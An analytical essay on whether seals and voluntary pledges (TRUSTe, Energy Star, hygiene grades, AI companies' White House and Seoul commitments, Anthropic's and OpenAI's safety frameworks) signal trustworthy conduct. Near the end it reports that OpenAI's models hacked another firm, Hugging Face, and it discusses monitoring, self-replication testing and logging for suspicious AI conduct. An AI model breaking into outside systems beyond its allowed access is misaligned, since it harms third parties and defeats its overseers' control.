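In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of online privacy practices. Fewer had one from BBBOnLine, the online arm of the Better Business Bureau, a US network of local business associations. Edelman compared sites with and without these seals among roughly half a million of the most popular websites, as listed by a large US internet provider.

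Edelman measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and tested them. The software entered a different email address in each form and counted the messages that arrived. It also downloaded the programs a site offered, installed each one on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman matched the results with the certifiers' own membership lists.

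| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. Before looking for a seal, a shopper should have put the odds that a site on the list was trustworthy at about 39 to 1, and seeing TRUSTe's seal should have lowered them to between 17 and 18 to 1. Nearly 95% of the certified sites were still trustworthy, so shoppers didn't need to avoid them, but they should not have trusted a site more because it had the seal.

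Certified sites might have done worse for reasons unrelated to the seal, so Edelman controlled for each site's traffic and for whether its address ended in .com, .org or something else. Sites with forms and downloads also have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests than sites without them, so he repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or email sign-up. Certified sites still did worse, but the gap was smaller, probably because some of the original difference came from the kinds of site that sought a seal. His estimates imply, very roughly, that a certified site in this group was one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy as an uncertified one.

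BBBOnLine's seal has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, which would make it useful evidence, but this figure depends on only three untrustworthy sites among the 287 certified. If four more had been untrustworthy, the rate would have matched that of uncertified sites. A random draw of 287 sites from the list would contain three or fewer untrustworthy ones about 7% of the time. Edelman's regressions also suggest that BBBOnLine's members behave better, but the results are not statistically significant. For sites with forms or downloads, his table shows the opposite sign, possibly by mistake, since his text says that members behave better there too.

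### Why bad sites could get a seal

TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Some of its rules only repeated existing requirements, such as the US law requiring an option to unsubscribe from emails and the credit-card networks' rule that card numbers be encrypted. TRUSTe charged certified sites up to $7,999 a year and earned no such fee from those it turned away. It had revoked only two certificates in its ten-year history, according to a TRUSTe fact sheet that Edelman cites. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its practices.

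These weaknesses explain how untrustworthy sites could get a seal, but not why they were more likely than good sites to have one. Untrustworthy sites may have had more to gain, since a well-known shop that people already trusted had little reason to pay for a seal.

BBBOnLine had stricter requirements for applicants, who had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and later closed the scheme to new applicants. The Better Business Bureau also ran a separate reliability seal with roughly fifty thousand members, whom it examined less closely. Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than members of the privacy scheme. The stricter privacy seal may have been better evidence of a firm's trustworthiness, but few shoppers would have seen it.

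TRUSTe's old membership lists fit Edelman's prediction that the quality of a scheme's members falls over time:

| Date | Members | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 28 | 0% |
| January 2000 | 1,467 | 1.8% |
| January 2002 | 1,532 | 2.6% |
| January 2006 | 1,554 | 3.4% |

The last figure is below 5.4%, apparently because it covers all of TRUSTe's members, not just those among the most popular sites. Most of the growth in membership came before 2000. After that, membership barely rose while the share of untrustworthy members almost doubled, which suggests that worse sites were replacing better ones. However, Edelman had no record of sites' past behavior, so he assumed that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it. A site that was honest when it joined and went bad later therefore counts as untrustworthy from the start.

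### TRUSTe's defence

Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor sold its own judgements about which websites were safe, so it stood to benefit if people lost faith in TRUSTe's seal. But SiteAdvisor applied the same largely automated tests to sites with and without a seal, and it is hard to see how Edelman could have biased them against TRUSTe's members.

TRUSTe replied in September 2006 that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification. But a certifier can reject some bad applicants and still certify a disproportionate number of bad sites if those sites are much more likely to apply. TRUSTe's better objection was that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid it to offer software bundled with advertising programs. Maxmoolah, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, had a privacy policy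 that allowed it to share users' email addresses. A tester who gave it an address received 485 emails in a week, possibly without the site breaking its privacy policy.

Edelman answered that users take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. Both positions can be right, because a seal can be accurate about a narrow matter and still mislead people who think it covers more. A company that certifies websites has little reason to correct them.

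TRUSTe also said that Maxmoolah had since left the programme, but Edelman pointed out that the company had held its certificate for at least 13 months. In a comment below TRUSTe's reply, Carolyn Hodge, writing as a TRUSTe employee, said that "Ben's job is to weed out the bad guys" and that TRUSTe's was to make companies change their practices. A certifier can reasonably choose to reform companies instead of excluding them, but shoppers saw the seal during the reform, and nothing on it showed that a company was on probation.

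In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed private certifiers such as TRUSTe as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. Fifteen years later it accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. Its complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, alleges that TRUSTe promised to recheck every certified company annually but skipped the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe also became a for-profit company in July 2008 but kept recertifying clients whose privacy policies described it as a non-profit.

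The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that TRUSTe settled in November 2014 without admitting wrongdoing, and that its chief executive said it regretted falling short of its own standards. TRUSTe paid $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed review. Each violation of the final order could cost up to $16,000, according to the FTC announcement. That is a more serious deterrent for a company with hundreds of clients.

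TRUSTe had promised in writing to review companies every year, and the FTC could use TRUSTe's own records to show that it had broken this promise. The FTC did not try to show that the unreviewed companies had treated their customers badly. Its case would have been much harder if TRUSTe had promised only to "promote trust".

### Energy Star

The Energy Star label was once easy to get by cheating. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, set up four fake manufacturers and applied for labels for 20 products that did not exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 received the label, two were rejected and three had received no answer when the investigation ended. The successful products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes.

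Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification, and this requirement stopped fake products only when officials made sure the verification had taken place. They did so for a fan and a light bulb, and rejected both. For an air cleaner, they accepted an emailed assurance that it met a safety standard, although the manufacturer's website showed a space heater with a feather duster attached. The fourth product, a string of decorative lights, was among those that got no answer.

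Real manufacturers seem to have been more honest than the fictitious ones GAO invented. The EPA ran the label with the Department of Energy, and its internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, bought DVD and audio equipment, monitors and printers and had a government laboratory test them. *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009) found that 118 of 120 labelled units met the standard. But so did 18 of 30 unlabelled units, and two of those used less standby power than 38 of the 40 labelled units in their category.

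On these figures, the label was informative, since 98% of labelled units met the standard and only 60% of the others did. But a shopper who assumed that an unlabelled unit was inefficient would often have been wrong, perhaps because some manufacturers never applied for the label. The sample included only 15 unlabelled models, and EPA disputed the watchdog's conclusions. The standard was also too easy to meet in some categories. EPA estimated that more than 87% of standard dishwashers would meet a specification set in 2008, so it wrote a stricter one that it expected 21% to meet.

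That change was part of a reform the two agencies had agreed in 2009, before GAO published its investigation. From January 2011, an outside body recognised by EPA had to certify every new product, based on tests in a recognised laboratory. The certifiers also had to retest some labelled models every year, taking them from shops or warehouses where possible so that manufacturers couldn't supply specially prepared samples. GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) reports that certifiers had to pick at least half of these models at random and could choose the rest for reasons such as an earlier failure or a competitor's request. Some manufacturers complained about the cost of certification and said they might participate less.

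EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports that certifiers tested 1,218 models in 2023 and found that 94% complied. EPA withdrew the label from 74 models that year, 45 of them lighting products, though some had failed their tests in earlier years. These figures show that companies now lose the label regularly, but they cannot show whether the reform made the label more accurate, because the 2009 tests covered only three kinds of product and the later ones partly targeted suspect models.

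Even before the reform, a manufacturer that lied about a refrigerator's electricity use risked being caught, because rivals could buy the refrigerator and test it. In a dispute that began with competitors' complaints, the Department of Energy ordered LG to remove the label from some models. An AI company's rivals can also test its released products, but buying those products does not give them access to the company's internal safety tests.

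### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Restaurants in Los Angeles County cannot opt out of health inspections. In 1998 the county introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. A restaurant with a C had to show customers its poor grade, whereas a website that TRUSTe rejected looked like any other site without a seal.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by Jin and Leslie, reported in 2003 that restaurants' inspection scores rose after the hygiene grade cards appeared, and that customers began to respond to changes in hygiene. According to the Transparency Policy Project's summary of their estimates, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. The Project also notes that the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% when the programme began to 83% by 2003. This increase could mean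 that kitchens became cleaner, which would be a success, or that inspectors became more generous, which would make an A weaker evidence of a clean kitchen. The grades alone cannot show which happened, because the same inspectors produced them throughout.

Testing whether hygiene scores identify cleaner businesses requires a separate measure of hygiene, just as Edelman had a separate measure for websites. One study used laboratory tests of food from businesses in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It found an association between hygiene scores and microbial contamination, according to the abstract in barfblog's *Make it mandatory*. This supports the idea that careful inspectors can tell cleaner kitchens from dirtier ones, at least where they follow a consistent procedure.

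Los Angeles became famous for the stronger claim that grades kept people out of hospital. Jin and Leslie compared hospital admissions in the county with those elsewhere in California before and after the county introduced grade cards. In the magazine Choices, they reported that admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%, and they considered the timing strong evidence that the cards caused the fall.

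Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that the timing may have been a coincidence. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the cards arrived. Illness then dropped sharply in 1998 across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading. When the researchers treated those counties as if they had introduced cards, the same method produced the same apparent effect. In a summary of their working paper, they add that a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so designs that guard against false positives are too weak to detect even a substantial benefit.

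Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, defended their original conclusion but conceded that the fall in Los Angeles, though pronounced when compared with central and northern California, was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of the south. The 20% estimate therefore holds only if cards in Los Angeles also made restaurants in neighbouring counties much safer, an idea that Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) challenged in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. The outbreak is the simpler explanation, so the 20% figure does not prove that grades improve health.

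After New York City introduced letter grades for restaurants, its rate of salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state between 2011 and 2015, compared with the five years before, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). This is encouraging, but it again compares one place with its surroundings, and other differences between the city and the state could have contributed.

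### Certificates for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the nearest AI equivalent of the environmental standard ISO 14001. To get a certificate, an organisation has to adopt a policy on AI, assign responsibility for it, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and keep reviewing its procedures. An outside certification body then audits these arrangements. The organisation chooses which activities to submit for audit, so a certificate may cover only part of its business.

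Like ISO 14001, the standard concerns procedures. It sets no maximum error rate and no level of danger at which a company must hold back a model. The Swiss Digital Trust Label is closer to a product label because it covers a particular digital service.

No well-known study has tested whether either of these marks identifies better firms, as Edelman did for website seals. Results for ISO 14001 and Responsible Care were mixed, so a certificate for AI management could plausibly identify better firms or fail to.

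Researchers could test whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification identifies better firms, at least among ordinary businesses. Any company that builds or uses AI can apply for it, so there should eventually be enough certified firms to compare with similar uncertified ones. Testers could send matched job applications to companies' hiring software, changing only the applicant's apparent sex or ethnicity, or ask customer-service chatbots questions with known answers. They would need to run the tests before and after each company earned its certificate. At the leading AI developers, they could test only released products this way, because outsiders need a company's permission to test an unreleased model.

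## How AI companies kept their shared pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. President Trump later rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but the commitments still stand.

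### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that kept the original wording, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats and whether it reports its models' limitations. A company earned a point for each question if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports.

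Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (75.6%). Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, although two people answering by coin toss would agree about half the time. The whole team settled the remaining answers by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. If two researchers with the same documents often disagreed about whether a company had kept its commitments, the public has little chance of agreeing.

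The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with four (13.3%), a gap of 70 percentage points between companies that had signed the same pledges. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, but even without Apple the gap is 47 percentage points, because the next lowest companies, Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI, each scored 36.7%.

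| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Eight companies got full marks because their models produced neither |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Two showed that they had empowered a trust and safety team |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Two had agreements giving the government access to their models |
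| Red-team models (attack them to find dangers) | 35% | Two covered every type of risk on the White House's list |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | None met the promise to help citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight scored zero |
| Protect models from theft | 23% | Ten scored zero |

Every company reported what its models could do, but fewer than a third reported the results of safety evaluations. Reporting capabilities is also good advertising, while safety results can put customers off, so this pattern is roughly what we would expect if codes mainly reassure people. However, some companies may have run evaluations without publishing the results.

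Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association concerned with AI safety, predicted a company's score much better than its signature did. The forum's six members averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%, and every member outscored every non-member. Membership itself could earn a company two of the 30 points, for sharing information with other companies, but that explains only about seven percentage points of the 34-point gap. The members also include some of the largest companies in the industry, which have the resources to publish more.

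Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. This gap is weak evidence that early signing is itself a sign of quality, because six of the seven July signers were the companies that made up the forum by the end of 2024. The seventh, Inflection, scored no better than the weakest of the September group.

### What the scores measure

The scores measure how much companies disclosed, which is only loosely related to what they did. Salesforce said it had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them, because it had not shown that they covered the kinds of risk in the commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept most of its promises in private and still scored badly.

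A company can also get a high score despite poor conduct. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, in one week. A whistleblower said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

A low score is stronger evidence of a broken promise for some pledges than for others. A company has good reasons not to describe in detail how it protects its models from theft, so a zero for security is weak evidence that its security is poor. But a company that pays outsiders to report flaws has to publicize the scheme, or nobody will send in a report. If researchers cannot find a bounty for AI flaws, there probably isn't one that works. The eight zeros for rewarding outsiders are therefore stronger evidence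 of broken promises than the ten zeros for security.

Some companies earned points for promises that did not apply to them. Palantir got four points for labelling audio and images, even though its main models produce neither. It got three more for protecting frontier models, because Wang and colleagues did not think it developed any. These seven points are half of its total of 14. Counting only the 23 questions that did apply lowers Palantir's score from 47% to 30%. Anthropic also got the four points for labelling, but without those questions its score only falls from 80% to 77%.

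The latest version of the paper gives two different averages for protecting models, 17% and 22.9%, and Palantir's score explains the difference. The company scores average 22.9% if Palantir gets the full three points and 17% if it gets zero. Those three points explain only about half of the difference between the overall average of 53.3% and the 52% in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025.

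The scoring was also generous in that Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a good step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some sexual exploitation of children.

None of this shows what difference signing made. OpenAI might have scored 83% without signing the White House commitments. Every company in the study had signed, so it had no non-signatories for comparison. Wang and colleagues also scored each company only once, so their data cannot show whether any of them improved after signing.

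The study also cannot show whether companies keep checkable promises more often than uncheckable ones. It scores a promise kept in secret as zero, so checkable promises would score better even if companies kept both kinds equally often. But the low score for bounties, which are easy to check, suggests that easy checking is not enough to ensure that companies keep a promise.

### Disputes over compliance

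Companies have tended to rate their own compliance more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty without saying whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

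In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, asked companies to account for their progress on each commitment. Ellen Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon with a general statement that described the company's red-teaming and watermarks and cited its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its security remarks mostly concerned protecting customers' data, whereas the White House commitment was about protecting unreleased models. Google went through the commitments one by one, but under red-teaming it began with a $10 million fund for outside safety researchers, which doesn't show how well Google tested its own models. Google added that it red-teamed its frontier models for national security risks, but it gave no results.

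Anthropic keeps a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same. This way of reporting is better because readers can see which action is supposed to satisfy which promise, even if they disagree that the actions are enough.

The White House commitments list the ability of models to copy themselves among the dangers that red-teaming should cover. In 2024 the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta replied that it did not test for self-replication specifically but did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be considered a precursor. This reply is only a partial answer because the commitment lists cyber capabilities and self-replication separately.

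The timing of safety reports has also caused arguments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.

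OpenAI had a better excuse than Google. The White House commitments it signed in July 2023 apply only to models more powerful than the current industry frontier, so a company can release a weaker model without a report and not break them. Google's defence that its model was experimental is harder to accept, because people could already use the model. But the commitments set no deadline for a report, so critics could call Google's report late but could not show that Google had broken its promise.

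### The Seoul frameworks

The pledge that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 is easier to check, because it specified a document and a date. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. They had to state at what point a risk would become intolerable and how they would stay below that point. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not stay below it.

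The governments did not publicly hold the companies to the deadline. The Paris summit's programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The Midas Project (2025), a small watchdog group, checked instead and found that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic.

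*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, counts six companies in the same results as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short. So a company could comply fully and still get a mediocre grade. The Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, including those that had published on time.

Four more companies later joined the pledge, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of what companies have published, shows that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had published frameworks, and that xAI had published a draft. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six signatories had published nothing similar: 01.AI,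 Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

In November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published the framework they had promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve published frameworks in December, by which time xAI had replaced its draft. A signature was therefore not a reliable sign that a company would publish a framework.

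METR also lists what each framework contains, which makes it possible to count how many signatories published the main things they had promised.

| What the company had published by December 2025 | Signatories, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | 12 |
| A framework with capability thresholds | 9 |
| A framework with conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A framework with conditions for halting development | 8 |
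| A framework with all of these | 6 |

The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The count may be slightly too strict, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by estimated risk instead of capability, and METR says it may have overlooked relevant passages. Still, the most valuable part of the pledge was the promise to stop development if a model is too dangerous, and only eight of the twenty companies had written down when they would do so.

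Even these conditions may be hard to apply. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed its thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions. Most companies also said only that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate". An outsider would have to establish what such a rule meant before showing that a company had broken it.

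Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria go well beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a company with a low score may still have kept its promises. Given these scores, though, a person who knew only that a company had published a framework would know very little about how it managed risk.

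### Did the Seoul pledge cause the frameworks?

The pledge plausibly prompted some companies to publish frameworks. METR's first review, in August 2024, covered three, and by December 2025 there were twelve, all from signatories. A company has some reason to meet a government's deadline for a specific document when journalists and campaigners can see who has missed it.

But the companies that had already done the work risked the least by signing. Anthropic had published its first framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a blog post on the announcement, judged from public information that Google and Anthropic were already doing good risk assessments for dangerous capabilities. The pledge is more likely to have changed the conduct of companies such as Naver or Amazon, though they might have published frameworks anyway as the practice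 spread.

The public learned more from the missed deadline than from the signatures. After it passed, anyone who checked could see that Microsoft had a framework and Mistral did not. This was useful evidence of whether the companies kept their pledges, but weaker evidence of how safely they build their models. People also had to look for it themselves or read a watchdog's report.

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, said in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that these still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the index's reviewers also found that four of the five companies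 had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

Mistral, which received a failing grade in the index, told Axios that the institute's approach penalised open models like its own. It argued that customers can build in the safety controls they need because they can modify the models and choose how to deploy them. This may be a fair complaint about the grade, but it doesn't excuse missing the Seoul deadline, because the Seoul text contained no exception for open models. Meta, which had also released its models openly, published a framework.

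New frameworks are becoming weaker evidence that companies keep voluntary promises, because a company that publishes one today may be obeying the law. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and the institute linked the latest round of updates to approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU.

### Pledges without a comparable record

Other joint pledges have no scorecard like the ones for the White House and Seoul commitments. The G7's code of conduct for advanced AI contains eleven commitments on matters such as risk management and transparency. Wang and colleagues note that companies have not signed it as they did some national commitments, so it is less clear which companies a critic could accuse of breaking it.

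In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed domestic commitments that closely resemble the Seoul ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment. They promised to red-team their models for severe threats and to be open about what the models can and cannot do. Outsiders may struggle to find out whether they have kept these promises. When the Future of Life Institute sent a survey to nine companies for its 2026 index, DeepSeek was one of four that did not respond.

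The Paris declaration on AI safety and security dates only from November 2026, so it is too early to say whether anyone has kept to it.

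## What AI companies did with their own safety rules

A company's own safety framework can be more specific than a joint pledge about when the company will hold back a model. The real test of a framework is whether the company follows it when doing so would delay a product or give a rival the lead. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to hold back models. OpenAI kept a similar promise and stopped some of its training that August.

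### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), describes the first as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The policy matched capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. According to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

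The policy is now in its ninth version. These are the main changes that loosened or narrowed it, mostly as the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes them:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests |
| March 2025 | No duty to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
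| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks were a likelier route to mass misuse |
| February 2026 | No general duty to hold back a dangerous model | Less careful developers would carry on regardless |
| July 2026 | Faster AI research crosses a threshold only if it seems likely to accelerate further | The threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement |

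Each reason is plausible, and Anthropic has tightened other parts of the policy. In April 2026, for instance, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports. But Anthropic made two of the changes just before the rules would have applied. In March 2025, it dropped a rule that would have required tests for ASL-4 by the time it switched on ASL-3 safeguards that May. It also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May.

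The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It would then wait until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs. Neither promise would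 apply if even one careless rival were near the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests had often been too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had acted slowly. It also doubted that any company could build the strongest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Its decision not to do so counts in its favour, because easier definitions would have made the promise look intact while requiring much less.

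### A threshold reached after the rewrite

Two weeks before it rewrote its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) said on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's first threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had met the new policy's threshold for AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The threshold requires AI to be a substantial cause of a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

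In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in Anthropic's private report, though most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

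The current policy does not require Anthropic to pause at this threshold. It calls for the company to log all its critical AI development work, search the logs for suspicious conduct by staff or AI systems, pursue ambitious security research and test its models' alignment systematically. The 2025 version did require Anthropic to hold back if the required safeguards were not ready, but it defined its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress differently, so it might not have stopped the company in November either.

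### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework labels the most dangerous capabilities "Critical." Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes the framework's promise to "halt further development" of a model at that level until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's because OpenAI's requirements apply until the company publicly invokes the exception, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay apply only once it has strong evidence about its competitors.

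AI companies' safety rules faced their first serious test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and experts told Fortune in July that OpenAI might have crossed its own red lines. On 7 August, OpenAI slowed the release of an unreleased model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks.

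OpenAI reported on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it ran smaller experiments. Many other workloads involving Astra were waiting for stronger security, but some of Astra's training and testing continued because that work already met the new requirements.

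It is unclear how much the framework contributed to the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical level. But OpenAI's post gives both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for slowing down, and does not say when the two weeks began. OpenAI's models had just hacked another firm, so it had good reason to stop and improve its security even without a framework.

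OpenAI also decided for itself what the rule required. In August it said only that Astra "may" be Critical. By 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, it was preparing to release the model with stronger safeguards. Continuing some of Astra's training was consistent with the promise only if OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards, and the framework let OpenAI judge whether it had.

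Even so, this is some of the best evidence that an AI company has followed a safety rule when it was expensive to do so. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. These claims come from the company itself, but a developer racing its rivals would not lightly postpone its largest training run. The rule may change, however, because OpenAI told Axios that it was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

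### Restraint with and without a promise

Anthropic also kept a promise when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. These included classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers for dangerous content. Anthropic applied the safeguards although it was unsure whether its models had definitively crossed the threshold, a doubt it could have used to justify waiting. But it also said the safeguards came at reasonable cost, so keeping this promise was a milder test than halting training would have been.

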